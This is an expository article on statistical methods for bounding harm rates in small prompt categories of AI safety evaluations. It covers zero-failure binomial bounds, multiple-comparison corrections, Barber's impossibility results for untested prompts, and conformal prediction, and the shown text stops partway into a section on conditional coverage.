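# Confidence bounds on harm rates for narrow prompt categories in AI evaluations

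## Harm rates, narrow categories and what a valid bound promises

An AI safety evaluation measures how often a language model responds harmfully. Evaluators give the model a set of prompts, and a person or a second model labels each response as harmful or harmless. The main result is usually the percentage of all responses labeled harmful. Many evaluations also include a percentage for each topic, language or style of request, and some of these categories contain only a few dozen prompts.

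Percentages from a few dozen prompts are very uncertain. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of the advice that language models give, the smallest family of prompts yielded at most 35 responses per model. One model, DeepSeek-V3, failed on 8 of its 35, or 22.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.1% to 39.0%. Most evaluations don't report a confidence interval. Only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics, according to a survey cited in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026).

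A narrow category is a set of prompts, fixed before testing, that makes up a small share of the evaluation and contains few tested prompts. Evaluators often have many more results from similar prompts outside the category. This raises the questions of whether they can reweight those results to get a tighter upper bound on the category's harm rate, and whether such a bound can be valid without strong assumptions about the model.

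### Three harm rates

Write X for a prompt and Y for the label on the response, with Y = 1 for a harmful response and Y = 0 for a harmless one. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt can draw a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. The harm rate of a single prompt x is the probability of a harmful response to it:

π(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) study this quantity in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. They hold one prompt fixed, so the only randomness comes from sampling the response. Evaluators can estimate the quantity by running the prompt many times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this by computing the share of failures among repeated responses to one prompt at one temperature (the setting that controls how random the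 sampling is).

The harm rate of a category G is the average of π(x) over the prompts in it, with common prompts counting for more than rare ones:

π(G) = P(Y = 1 | X in G)

A similarity-weighted harm rate is an average around a chosen prompt x, and it can reach across category borders. It needs a similarity weight H(x, x′), a non-negative number that is large when the prompts x and x′ are alike and falls as the distance between them grows. The weighted rate is

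π_H(x) = E[H(x, X) π(X)] / E[H(x, X)]

where E stands for the average over the whole population of prompts. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe this as blurring the target. If H equals 1 for two prompts in the same category and 0 otherwise, the blurred rate is simply the category's rate.

These rates can differ widely. Suppose that a category holds 100 equally common prompts with an average harm rate of 4%, and that one of them has a rate of 30%. Another 300 milder prompts are close to the category but outside it, and their average rate is 1%. An analyst gives weight 1 to prompts in the category and weight ½ to the milder ones. The weighted rate around the dangerous prompt is then (100 × 4% + 150 × 1%) / 250, or 2.2%. All three harm rates are correct, but a bound on the weighted rate does not bound the dangerous prompt's own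 rate of 30%.

Published results mix up such quantities. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. As a rate per prompt, this gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Users receive individual responses, and the rate per response cannot be calculated from the published figures.

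What an evaluator can prove also depends on which rate they target. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct intervals for the category rate and the blurred rate that need no assumption about how π(x) varies from prompt to prompt. For the blurred rate, they keep each tested prompt with a probability proportional to its similarity weight, so the kept prompts behave like a random sample from the weighted population. But Barber (2020) proved in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that an assumption-free interval for the harm rate of a single untested prompt cannot shrink to zero width, however many other prompts the evaluators test.

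### Coverage, and what it leaves open

A confidence interval is a range, computed from data, that should contain an unknown rate. Its coverage is the probability that it does so over repeated evaluations, each with a fresh sample of prompts and responses. An interval is valid, or honest, if its coverage is at least the stated level for every distribution that the assumptions allow. It is distribution-free if the only assumption is independent sampling and prompts and outcomes may have any distribution. The stated level, such as 95%, describes the procedure rather than any single computed bound, which is either above or below the true rate.

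A prediction interval should contain the next outcome, rather than the harm rate. Since Y can only be 0 or 1, the useful prediction sets are {0}, {1} and {0, 1}. For a prompt with a harm rate of 3%, {0} is a valid 95% prediction set because 97% of responses will be harmless. The same set would be valid at a harm rate of 0.01% or 4.9%, even though the difference matters a lot to a safety team. At a harm rate of 30%, the only set with 95% coverage is {0, 1}, even for someone who knows the rate exactly. Barber concludes that predictive coverage is not a meaningful goal when labels are noisy, and that the label probability should be estimated instead. Much of the work on similarity weighting belongs to conformal prediction, a family of methods that mainly produce prediction sets, and a guarantee for those sets does not automatically apply to harm rates.

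Coverage can also be high on average while failing for a narrow category. Marginal coverage is averaged over all prompts, while conditional coverage holds separately for each prompt or each group. Suppose 95% of the prompts in an evaluation are ordinary, each with a harm rate of 1%, and the other 5% belong to a narrow category, each with a harm rate of 40%. If an analyst reports the interval from 0 to 5% for every prompt, marginal coverage is 95%, but the interval misses the true rate for every prompt in the narrow category.

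| | Share of prompts | True harm rate | Reported interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 95% | 1% | 0–5% | 100% |
| Narrow category | 5% | 40% | 0–5% | 0% |
| All prompts | 100% | 2.95% on average | 0–5% | 95% |

The analyst can truthfully report 95% coverage even though the interval is wrong for every prompt in the category. Angelopoulos and colleagues point to the same weakness in standard conformal prediction, whose marginal guarantee allows systematic undercoverage in one subgroup if overcoverage in another offsets it. The smaller the category, the less its failures change the average, so a marginal guarantee protects narrow categories least.

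### The bound for a category with no failures

Suppose a narrow category consists of requests for help in secretly tracking a former partner's phone. Evaluators draw 20 such prompts at random, run each one once, and find no harmful responses. The observed harm rate is zero, but this does not show that the true rate is zero.

Let p be the category's true harm rate. Each test is harmless with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls as p rises. At p = 5%, a clean run of 20 has a probability of 36%, which is no surprise at all. At p = 10% it has a probability of 12%. The upper bound u is the rate at which a clean run becomes just as improbable as the error level α that the evaluator is willing to accept:

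(1 − u)ⁿ = α, and therefore u = 1 − α^(1/n)

With α = 0.05 and n = 20, u is about 13.9%. This bound is the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, the exact binomial interval for a rate. With k failures, u is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability α. One failure among the 20 prompts would raise the bound to about 21.6%.

The bound is valid for any true rate p. It falls below p only when the number of failures is so low that, at rate p, the probability of seeing that many or fewer is under α. Together, these low counts have a probability below α, so the bound is too low in at most a share α of evaluations. *COIN* (2025), a method for deciding which of a language model's answers to accept, uses the same bound and includes a formal proof of its coverage.

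Nazeri and colleagues use the formula 1 − (α/2)^(1/n) because they want a two-sided interval and split the permitted error between its ends. For the 20 clean prompts, this gives 16.8%. A safety claim usually needs only the upper end, so the one-sided figure of 13.9% applies here.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of a well-known shortcut. After n operations without a given complication, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n, provided that n is above 30. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Halving the bound therefore takes twice as many clean prompts, and lowering it from 13.9% to 1% takes about 300 in total. Kaur puts the exact number at 299 and finds that seven of eight widely used evaluation suites are at least that large. Those suites are big enough as wholes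 to support a claim at the 1% level, but their narrow categories usually are not.

For the category as a whole, the 13.9% bound is already distribution-free. It does not require the 20 prompts to have equal or similar harm rates. A prompt drawn at random from the category produces a harmful response with probability π(G), the category's average harm rate, however much the rates vary between prompts. The number of failures has the same distribution whether one prompt in ten always fails and the rest never do, or every prompt fails 10% of the time. The evaluator does not need an embedding, a similarity measure or a theory of the model's behaviour.

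The bound's problem is its width, and a better formula will not fix that. Suppose another rule gave an upper bound of 10% after 20 clean prompts. If the true rate were 11%, a clean run would still occur with probability 9.7%, and the bound would then be too low. The rule's error rate would exceed the permitted 5%. The same reasoning excludes every figure below 13.9%, so no fixed rule that uses only these 20 labels can give a lower valid bound. More general methods give wider bounds. The interval that Angelopoulos and colleagues construct for category averages works for any bounded score, not only 0 and 1, and with 20 observations it extends 30 percentage points on either side of the observed mean.

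### Fifty categories at once

Evaluations usually report on several categories. Suppose this one has 50, each with 20 tested prompts and its own 95% bound. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If the chance were exactly 5% for every bound and the errors were independent, at least one bound would be too low in 92% of evaluations.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the error level among the bounds. The probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities (the union bound). Fifty bounds, each with an error level of 0.05/50 = 0.001, are therefore all correct with probability at least 95%. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), on AI agents that reuse a benchmark to judge their own changes, divides the error level among several Clopper–Pearson limits in the same way.

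The correction is expensive when samples are small. For 20 clean prompts the bound becomes 1 − 0.001^(1/20), or about 29%.

| Clean prompts in the category | 95% upper bound, one category | Upper bound with 50 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 29.2% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 6.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 688 | 0.4% | 1.0% |

Arawjo warns against overly conservative corrections in small evaluations, especially Bonferroni when the comparisons share test items and are therefore strongly dependent. That concern matters little here. If the 50 categories have separate, independently drawn prompts, the exact correction for independent bounds gives 29.1%, compared with 29.2% under Bonferroni.

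Whether an evaluator needs the correction depends on the claim. A team that chose phone tracking from the start and reports on nothing else can use 13.9%. A team needs 29% if it claims that all 50 categories lie below their bounds, or if it looks through the 50 results before picking one to report. Suppose, for example, that every category has a true harm rate of 15%. Each category then has only a 3.9% chance of a clean run of 20, but the chance that at least one of the 50 comes out clean is 86%. If the team publishes a clean category with a bound of 13.9%, that bound is always below the true rate.

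### The similar prompts

The evaluators in the running example have also tested 400 prompts that resemble the category but fall outside it. These prompts ask for help in tracking an employee, a teenager or someone who owes money. Two responses were harmful, a rate of 0.5%. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the harm rate for this neighbouring group is about 1.6%, if the 400 prompts are treated as a random sample from it.

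The contrast with 13.9% shows why borrowing is appealing. If requests to track a former partner fail about as often as requests to track an employee, the evaluators know much more than they could learn from their 20 prompts alone. Without borrowing, they would need about 280 more clean prompts in the category to reach a bound of 1%, and it may be hard to write that many distinct prompts for a narrow kind of request.

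But the 1.6% is a bound on a different rate. The labels on the 400 prompts are informative about phone tracking between former partners only if harm rates are similar in the two groups, and the sampling design doesn't ensure this. Safety training might have covered one kind of request thoroughly and missed the other. How much we can infer from the 400 results depends on an assumed limit on how much the rates differ, called a smoothness bound.

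*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that upper 95% bounds, chosen to be conservative, may backfire when used in later predictions or decisions. It recommends a Bayesian analysis instead, with all the available information in the prior distribution. A decision-maker who must act on a single best judgement has good reason to follow this advice. But the resulting bound is only as good as the prior, and a prior under which similar prompts fail at similar rates already contains the disputed assumption.

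### Conditions assumed from here on

Even the plain Clopper–Pearson bound rests on three conditions, and a method that borrows from similar prompts inherits all of them.

The tested prompts must be independent random draws from the population the claim covers. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models use long-term memories, states this assumption and notes that several responses to the same prompt are not independent, since they tend to share failure modes. Twenty clean responses to 20 prompts support the bound of 13.9%. If the 20 responses came from 4 prompts run five times each, and each prompt either always failed or never failed, the evaluators would in effect have 4 observations and a bound of 53%. Prompts written from a common template also reduce the effective number of observations, but less severely. Under the standard correction Kaur describes, 20 prompts in two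 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, carry about as much information as 10 or 11 independent prompts.

Hand-written benchmarks rarely meet the sampling condition with respect to real use. Kaur compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Kaur also points out that a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no upper limit on the harm rate under another unless some assumption links the two. The bounds here therefore apply to the population the evaluators sampled from, which may differ from the prompts that users write.

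The labels must be correct. If a judge model misses half of all harmful responses and never flags a harmless one, 20 responses with no flags bound the rate of *flagged* responses at 13.9%, but the rate of harmful responses only at about 28%. A judge can have this problem even if it agrees well with human raters on average. Arawjo describes a case where a judge with "substantial agreement" would have led researchers to publish a spurious finding, and recommends correcting the statistics with a smaller set of human labels.

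The categories must not depend on the results. Angelopoulos and colleagues likewise require the analyst to fix groups in advance or choose them with separate data. If an evaluator notices three failures, draws a category boundary that excludes them and then computes a bound for the remaining prompts, that bound has no guarantee. A Bonferroni correction for 50 listed categories does not fix this, because the evaluator could have drawn far more than 50 boundaries. Kaur proposes that laboratories register their harm categories, sampling strategy and decision criteria before they make deployment decisions.

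## Why no assumption-free interval can pin down the harm rate of an untested prompt

The bound of 13.9% from 20 clean phone-tracking prompts applies to the average harm rate over the category, and individual prompts could have far higher rates. A safety team may want a bound for the next such request, which nobody has tested. Barber worked out how much evaluators can learn about an untested prompt from the tested ones if they assume only that the prompts are independent draws from one population.

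### What the interval has to achieve

Evaluators run n prompts once each and label the responses. From the results they derive a rule C, which assigns an interval to any prompt, tested or not. They then draw a new prompt X from the same population. Barber calls C a distribution-free confidence interval at level 1 − α if

P(π(X) lies in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, for every distribution of prompts and labels

Barber requires only marginal coverage, meaning that the coverage probability is averaged over the tested prompts, their labels and the new prompt. Any rule with conditional coverage for each prompt also has marginal coverage, so the limits below apply to it too.

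Barber's theorems also assume that the distribution of prompts is nonatomic, meaning that no single prompt has a positive probability, so the same prompt never comes up twice. This is an idealisation, because real prompts are finite strings of text. It is a good approximation when the wording varies so much that evaluators almost never draw the same prompt again.

### Two populations with the same data

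Suppose every prompt in a large population has a harm rate of 1%. Evaluators run 1,000 of them once each and get about 10 harmful responses, with no pattern in which prompts produced them. A narrow interval around 1% seems reasonable for the next prompt's harm rate.

In a second population, 1% of the prompts always produce a harmful response and the other 99% never do. The vulnerable prompts are scattered at random, so a prompt's neighbours don't help predict whether it is vulnerable. Here too, 1,000 tests give about 10 harmful responses with no pattern. In both populations, each new prompt has a 1% chance of a harmful label, independently of the others. Any given set of results is therefore as likely under one population as under the other, and more data of the same kind will not help tell them apart.

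The interval from 0.5% to 1.5% contains the harm rate of every prompt in the first population but of no prompt in the second. The evaluators can't know which population they have, so a valid rule has to work for both. The interval from 0 to 1.5% works for both because it misses only the vulnerable 1% of the second population, and a valid rule may miss up to 5%.

This solution fails if the rate is 10% instead of 1%. In the second population, 10% of the prompts would then have a harm rate of 100%, and an interval that stops short of 100% would miss all of them. A valid 95% rule must therefore give intervals that reach 100% at least half of the time.

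Barber's Theorem 1 shows that any distribution-free confidence interval for π(X) must also contain the new prompt's label, 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − α in every population where prompts never repeat. This is surprising because a confidence interval for a rate is usually much narrower than a range for the next outcome. Barber gives the example of a population where every prompt has a rate of 50%. At the 95% level, the interval must then contain both 0 and 1 at least 90% of the time, however large the sample is.

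### The proof

The second population was "scattered at random", and a proof must specify the distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short version of the argument, which they call the sample–resample construction.

1. Imagine drawing a list of M prompts from the original population, with M much larger than n. Run each prompt once and write its label next to it.
2. Treat the list as a population in its own right. Draws come from it at random, with replacement, and a prompt always produces the label written next to it. The prompts on the list are all different, so each has a harm rate of exactly 0 or 1, equal to its label.
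3. The rule is valid for every distribution, including this one. Here the harm rate and the label are the same number, so the rule contains the new prompt's label with probability at least 1 − α.
4. Now compare the list with the original population. As long as the n tested prompts and the new one are n + 1 different entries, they have the same distribution as n + 1 fresh draws from the original population. The probability that some entry comes up twice is at most n(n + 1)/2M.
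5. In the original population, the rule must therefore contain the label with probability at least 1 − α − n(n + 1)/2M. The list exists only in the proof, so M can be as large as we like, and the last term disappears.

With 420 tests and a list of 10 million prompts, the last term is 0.9 percentage points. With a list of a billion, it is below 0.01 percentage points.

The construction also explains why results on similar prompts do not help by themselves. Two prompts on the list with almost identical wording can have harm rates of 0 and 1. Barber notes that this can happen even if harm rates in the original population vary smoothly. An evaluator who has run each prompt once cannot rule this out.

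Barber's proof is more general than this one. It attaches a harm rate Z to each prompt on the list, where Z can be any number between 0 and 1 as long as its average for a prompt x is π(x). The interval must contain Z with probability at least 1 − α, however Z varies. This generality matters for the interval's length because, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, the set {0, 0.5, 1} always contains the label but has a total length of zero. To exclude such sets, the proof must include populations with intermediate harm rates.

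### The minimum length

Theorem 2 gives a lower limit on the expected length of any distribution-free interval. If every prompt has the same harm rate t, with t at most ½ and α below ½, the limit is

ℓ(t, α) = t/(2α) when t ≤ α

ℓ(t, α) = 1 − α/(2t) when t > α

Length here is a fraction of the full range from 0 to 1. The limits are symmetric around ½, so a rate of 90% has the same limit as a rate of 10%.

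To derive the value for a rate of 1% and α = 0.05, suppose that 90% of the prompts in an alternative population have a harm rate of zero, while the other 10% have rates spread evenly between 0 and 20%. The average rate in this population is also 1%, so we can't use single runs to distinguish it from a population where every prompt has a rate of 1%. A valid rule can miss the rates of at most 5% of these prompts, so even if it covers all the zero rates, it must cover at least half of the remaining 10%. The interval must therefore contain a rate drawn evenly from 0 to 20% at least half of the time, which makes its expected length at least half of 0.20, or 0.10.

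For a rate of 10%, the alternative is a population where 80% of prompts never fail and 20% have rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. An interval that misses 5% of all prompts can miss at most a quarter of that 20%, so its average width must be at least 0.75.

The formula does not include the number of tests, so an evaluator with a billion labels faces the same limit as one with a thousand. The limit applies even if the true harm rates are constant or very smooth, because the evaluator cannot establish this from the data.

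When harm rates differ between prompts, a rule can have a higher error rate a(t) for prompts with some harm rates t than for others, provided that the error rates average at most α. Barber's general limit, L_α, is the smallest average of ℓ(t, a(t)) over all choices of a(t) that meet this condition. If all harm rates lie between t and 1 − t, then L_α is at least ℓ(t, α).

Some judges grade harmfulness on a scale rather than yes or no. Barber left open whether a similar limit holds for bounded scores, because no such limit can hold for noiseless scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a limit that depends on the noise. For scores between 0 and 1, the expected length of the interval is at least 2(1 − α)σ², where σ² is a lower bound on the variance of repeated scores for one prompt. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the expected length is at least 0.076 at the 95% level. For yes-or-no labels,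 this limit is weaker than Barber's. At a harm rate of 1%, it is 0.019 instead of 0.10.

Training a model to predict each prompt's harm rate has the same problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that any distribution-free upper bound on such a predictor's average error must almost always be at least the average of π(X)(1 − π(X)). If every prompt has a harm rate of 1%, this average is 0.99 percentage points. A predictor that outputs zero for every prompt has an average error of 1 percentage point, so without assumptions no predictor, however accurate, can be certified as noticeably better.

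### Rare harms and Markov's inequality

Although a limit of 0.10 is far from zero, it is still well below 1, so for rare harms evaluators can say something useful about an untested prompt without assuming anything about similarity.

Suppose evaluators know that the average harm rate is 1%. If more than 5% of prompts had rates above 20%, those prompts alone would bring the average above 1%. So at least 95% of prompts have a harm rate of 20% or less, and 20% is a valid 95% upper bound for a prompt drawn at random. This is Markov's inequality, which applies to any quantity that cannot be negative. For an average rate t and a confidence level of 1 − α, the upper bound is t/α.

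A fixed upper bound can't be lower than 20%. The average would also be 1% if slightly more than 5% of prompts failed at a rate just under 20% and the rest never failed. A bound below that rate would miss too many prompts.

The interval from 0 to 20% is twice as long as Barber's limit of 0.10. To attain the limit, the rule has to use a random number. The evaluator draws V uniformly between 0 and 1 and reports the interval from 0 to V × t/α. With an average rate of 1%, the upper end is uniformly distributed between 0 and 20%, so the expected length is 0.10. If a prompt's harm rate r is no higher than t/α, the interval covers it with probability 1 − αr/t. Averaged over all prompts, the coverage probability is at least 1 − α.

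| Average harm rate t | Minimum expected length if all prompts have rate t | Fixed 95% upper bound, t/α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 2% |
| 1% | 0.10 | 20% |
| 5% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.75 | 100% |
| 50% | 0.95 | 100% |

The randomised version is of little use in a safety report. Two teams with the same data would publish different bounds, and with an average rate of 1%, one report in 20 would give an upper bound below the average. The fixed bound is more practical, but it is 20 times the average rate, so it becomes uninformative once the average reaches 5%.

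The bound also applies only to a prompt drawn at random. Up to 5% of prompts can have harm rates above it, and it does not cover a prompt that an attacker has selected because it works.

### When the average is unknown

In practice, evaluators have to estimate the average from the same tests. In the example of the 20 clean phone-tracking prompts, a rule could report some upper bound b after a clean run and 100% after any failure. This rule is wrong only if the run is clean and the next prompt's harm rate is above b.

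Let q be the share of prompts with rates above b. The category's average is then at least qb, and the probability of an error is at most

q(1 − qb)²⁰

This is largest at q = 1/(21b), where it equals (20/21)²⁰/(21b). Setting that maximum to 0.05 gives b = 35.9%. After 20 clean tests, no fixed rule that gives every prompt the same bound can use a bound below 35.9%, because the guarantee would fail for a population that attains the maximum.

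The evaluators therefore have two assumption-free 95% bounds from the same 20 tests. The category's average harm rate is bounded at 13.9%, and the harm rate of a new prompt drawn at random from the category is bounded at 35.9%. The 400 results on similar prompts do not lower either bound.

The gap is smaller than a factor of 20 because one error allowance covers both the uncertainty about the average and the variation between prompts. The guarantee is therefore weaker than it may appear. In the worst case, about 13% of the category's prompts have a harm rate of 36%. A clean run of 20 then occurs in 38% of evaluations, and in each of these, 13% of new prompts lie above the bound. The overall error is 5% only because the other evaluations contain a failure, so the reported bound is 100%.

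A team could set a stricter requirement, that with 99% confidence the evaluation produces a bound that holds for at least 96% of prompts. After n clean tests, this bound is (1 − 0.01^(1/n))/0.04. With 1,000 clean prompts, it is 11.5%. With 20, the formula gives more than 100%, so the tests put no limit on a new prompt's harm rate under this requirement.

### A procedure that nearly reaches the limit

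Barber also constructed a rule whose intervals approach the lower limit on length when harm rates are predictable enough. The rule groups prompts into regions, pools the results in each region and applies the randomised Markov bound there.

The evaluator divides the space of prompts into M regions. One way is to train a predictor on half of the data and group prompts with similar predicted harm rates. The evaluator then uses the other half to estimate each region's share of prompts and its harm rate. To make it unlikely that sampling error leaves the interval too short, the evaluator raises the estimated shares and moves the estimated rates towards 50%, the hardest rate to cover. The evaluator then divides the permitted error among the regions to minimise the average interval length. For a new prompt, the evaluator finds its region, draws a random number and reports the corresponding interval.

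The coverage guarantee holds for any partition, including a useless one. A poor partition only makes the intervals longer. Barber measures its quality by the "blur", the average difference between a prompt's harm rate and the rate of its region. The expected length is at most

L_α + √(2 × blur/α) + c√(M log n/(αn))

where c is a constant. The last term shrinks as the sample grows, provided that there are not too many regions. The middle term shrinks only if the regions become nearly uniform, and it does so slowly. At α = 0.05, a blur of 0.1 percentage points still allows 0.20 of extra length.

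The construction mainly shows that the lower limit is close to the truth, and it works poorly for narrow categories. With a single region and 20 clean prompts, the safety correction raises the estimated harm rate from 0 to the maximum of 50%. The procedure then returns the whole range from 0 to 1 about 98% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

Dividing the error allowance among regions can concentrate the errors on the prompts that can fail, which a safety team would not want. Suppose 90% of prompts never fail, 10% have a harm rate of 10%, and the evaluator knows which are which. The harmless region needs no error allowance, because the interval there can be just the number 0. The valid rule with the shortest average interval gives the whole allowance to the other region, where it draws the upper end of the interval at random between 0 and 20%. The average length falls to 0.01, compared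 with 0.10 without the partition. Overall coverage is still 95%, but it is only 50% for the prompts that can fail.

### Earlier results and their relatives

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that a bounded confidence interval for a mean is impossible without some restriction on the distribution. Romano and Wolf (2000) started from this result in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency*.

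Rare extreme values make it difficult to bound an average from a sample. Suppose almost all incidents cost nothing, but one in a million costs a trillion dollars. The average cost is a million dollars per incident, yet a sample of 1,000 incidents has a 99.9% chance of showing no cost. Harm labels avoid this problem because they can only be 0 or 1, so an event with a probability of one in a million changes the harm rate by at most one in a million. This is why the Clopper–Pearson bound for a category's average harm rate works without further assumptions.

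Barber's limit has a different cause. The outcomes are bounded, but harm rates can vary arbitrarily from one prompt to the next. Nouretdinov, Vovk and colleagues published an early related result in *Pattern Recognition and Density Estimation Under the General I.i.d. Assumption* (2001), concluding that density estimation requires assumptions beyond independent sampling. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer took this further in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, which calls rules of Barber's kind "weakly valid probability estimators". According to Barber, they showed that such an interval can exclude both 0 and 1 with probability at most α, and their construction is enough to prove Theorem 1. Barber added the exact minimum length and a procedure that approaches it.

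Replacing the average with the median does not remove the limit either. It does avoid the problem that Bahadur and Savage found, because the median is insensitive to extreme values. But in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference*, Medarametla and Candès (2021) prove that when points never repeat, a distribution-free interval for the median outcome at a new point must also contain the outcome at that point with probability at least 1 − α. The sample–resample argument explains this, since each prompt on the imagined list has only one outcome, which is both its mean and its median.

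They also prove, in the other direction, that a prediction interval with coverage 1 − α/2 contains the median with probability at least 1 − α. If the median lies above the interval, for example, the outcome has at least a 50% chance of lying above it too, so the interval misses the median at most twice as often as it misses the outcome. A standard conformal interval at 97.5% is therefore a valid 95% interval for the median. This doesn't help with yes-or-no harm labels, because the median is 0 at any harm rate below 50%, so a prompt that fails 3% of the time has the same median as one that fails 30% of the time.

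Recent work has found similar limits for other targets. In *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects*, Tao, Zhou and Yang (2026) study the difference between a person's outcomes with and without a treatment. Researchers observe only one of the two outcomes, and any distribution-free prediction set for the difference must have infinite expected length. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses hypothesis tests to derive the corresponding limits for prediction sets that must be valid at each point.

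### Running prompts more than once

The proof depends on each prompt appearing only once in the data. With language models, evaluators can remove this condition by running prompts again.

If only one prompt is of interest, running it repeatedly solves the problem, though the prompt is then no longer untested. If 299 independent runs are all harmless, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the prompt's harm rate is 1%, regardless of the results on other prompts.

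Repeated runs also help with prompts that remain untested. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts failed in one of the two populations with an average harm rate of 1%. If every prompt has a rate of 1%, there is a 90% chance that none of the 10 fails when the evaluators rerun them. If 1% of prompts always fail, all 10 will fail again. Two runs per prompt are enough to estimate how much harm rates vary across the population, because the covariance between a prompt's two labels equals the variance of π(X).

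Running each prompt many times allows an even simpler bound. Suppose the evaluators draw 19 prompts at random and run each one so often that they know its harm rate almost exactly. A 20th random prompt is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of having a higher rate than all the others. The highest of the 19 measured rates is therefore a 95% upper bound on the next prompt's rate. If all 19 rates are below 0.5%, the bound is also below 0.5%, whereas 20 single runs could not give a bound below 35.9%.

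### Prompt spaces with repeats

Some evaluations build prompts from templates, with a fixed list of options for each blank. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, and a few may come up more than once by chance. In *Distribution-free inference for regression*, Lee and Barber (2021) found how many possible prompts there can be before Barber's limit applies in full.

Whether the interval can shrink to zero depends on the "effective support size" M, the smallest number of prompts that together make up most of the population. If M is much larger than n², where n is the number of tests, repeats are so rare that the prompts behave like a nonatomic population, and the interval cannot shrink to zero. If M is much smaller than n², the interval can shrink to zero, and its best possible length is proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2), so four times as many tests halve it.

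The threshold is n² because repeats depend on pairs of tests. Suppose a template for phone-tracking requests has 20,000 equally likely versions and the evaluators draw 420 of them. These tests cover about 2% of the versions but form 87,990 pairs, of which about four should match. Because prompts repeat at random, the matching pairs are evidence about the whole population, including the untested prompts.

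Lee and Barber turn this into a procedure. The evaluator starts with any predictor's guess at each prompt's harm rate. For each repeated prompt, the evaluator compares the observed failure rate with the guess and subtracts the part of the difference that sampling noise would explain. This estimates the predictor's overall error, and the interval extends that far around each guess, with a margin for uncertainty. The interval is valid even if the guesses are bad, but bad guesses make it wide.

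The constants make the procedure impractical for now. At the 95% level, its formula gives the whole range from 0 to 1 for any sample below about 1.3 million labels, however few prompts are possible. Lee and Barber say the construction may not be optimal and leave a practical algorithm to future work.

When there are very few possible prompts, evaluators can skip these methods and compute a separate interval for each prompt from its own labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with K possible prompts and n labels in total, the average length of such intervals at the 95% level is at most 3.84√(K/n), which is about 0.12 for 20 prompts and 20,000 labels.

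### Which assumptions help

Evaluators who generate their own prompts often know the distribution of prompts exactly. Lee and Barber prove that their lower limit on the interval's length stays the same even with this knowledge. The two populations with an average rate of 1% could contain the same prompts in the same proportions and differ only in how the model responds to them.

A useful assumption therefore has to restrict the harm rates themselves. One option is a smoothness bound, which excludes populations where near-identical prompts have rates of 0 and 1. Lee and Barber note that intervals can shrink at a known speed if the analyst knows how smooth the rates are, but cannot shrink that fast if the analyst has to learn this from the data. The evaluators in the running example would have to justify the smoothness bound with something other than their 420 single runs.

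## Validity for groups: which promises can be kept and what they cost

Evaluators who can't justify a smoothness bound can settle for a weaker guarantee, such as one for each group of prompts rather than for each untested prompt. Most research on group guarantees concerns prediction intervals rather than confidence intervals for harm rates. It is still relevant because a shortage of prompts in a category limits both kinds of interval, and because the similarity-weighted methods build on the same algorithm.

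### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a judge model grades each response from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful), and evaluators want an upper limit on the grade of the next response. Split conformal prediction produces this limit in four steps.

1. Use one part of the data to train a predictor of a prompt's grade.
2. Run n other prompts, called the calibration set. Give each a score, here the actual grade minus the predicted grade.
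3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. This is the threshold. If the position is higher than n, the threshold is infinite.
4. For a new prompt, report the interval from 0 to the predicted grade plus the threshold.

With 420 calibration prompts and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 400th smallest score. If the prompts are independent draws from one population, the new prompt's score is equally likely to take any rank among the 421, so it lies at or below the threshold with probability at least 95%. This guarantee holds however poor the predictor is, since poor predictions only make the intervals longer. The method needs at least 19 calibration prompts at the 95% level, because with 18 the threshold would have to be the 19th smallest score, which does not exist.

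This is a marginal guarantee, and a rule that keeps its intervals short on average may cover unusual inputs poorly. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, illustrate this with an input and an outcome that are independent and normally distributed. The smallest prediction region with 90% coverage is a circle. It covers 97% of outcomes at the most common input, but none for the 3% of inputs furthest from the mean, which fall outside the circle and get an empty interval.

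### Coverage for each prompt

The strictest requirement is conditional coverage for each prompt:

P(Y lies in C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for every distribution and almost every prompt x

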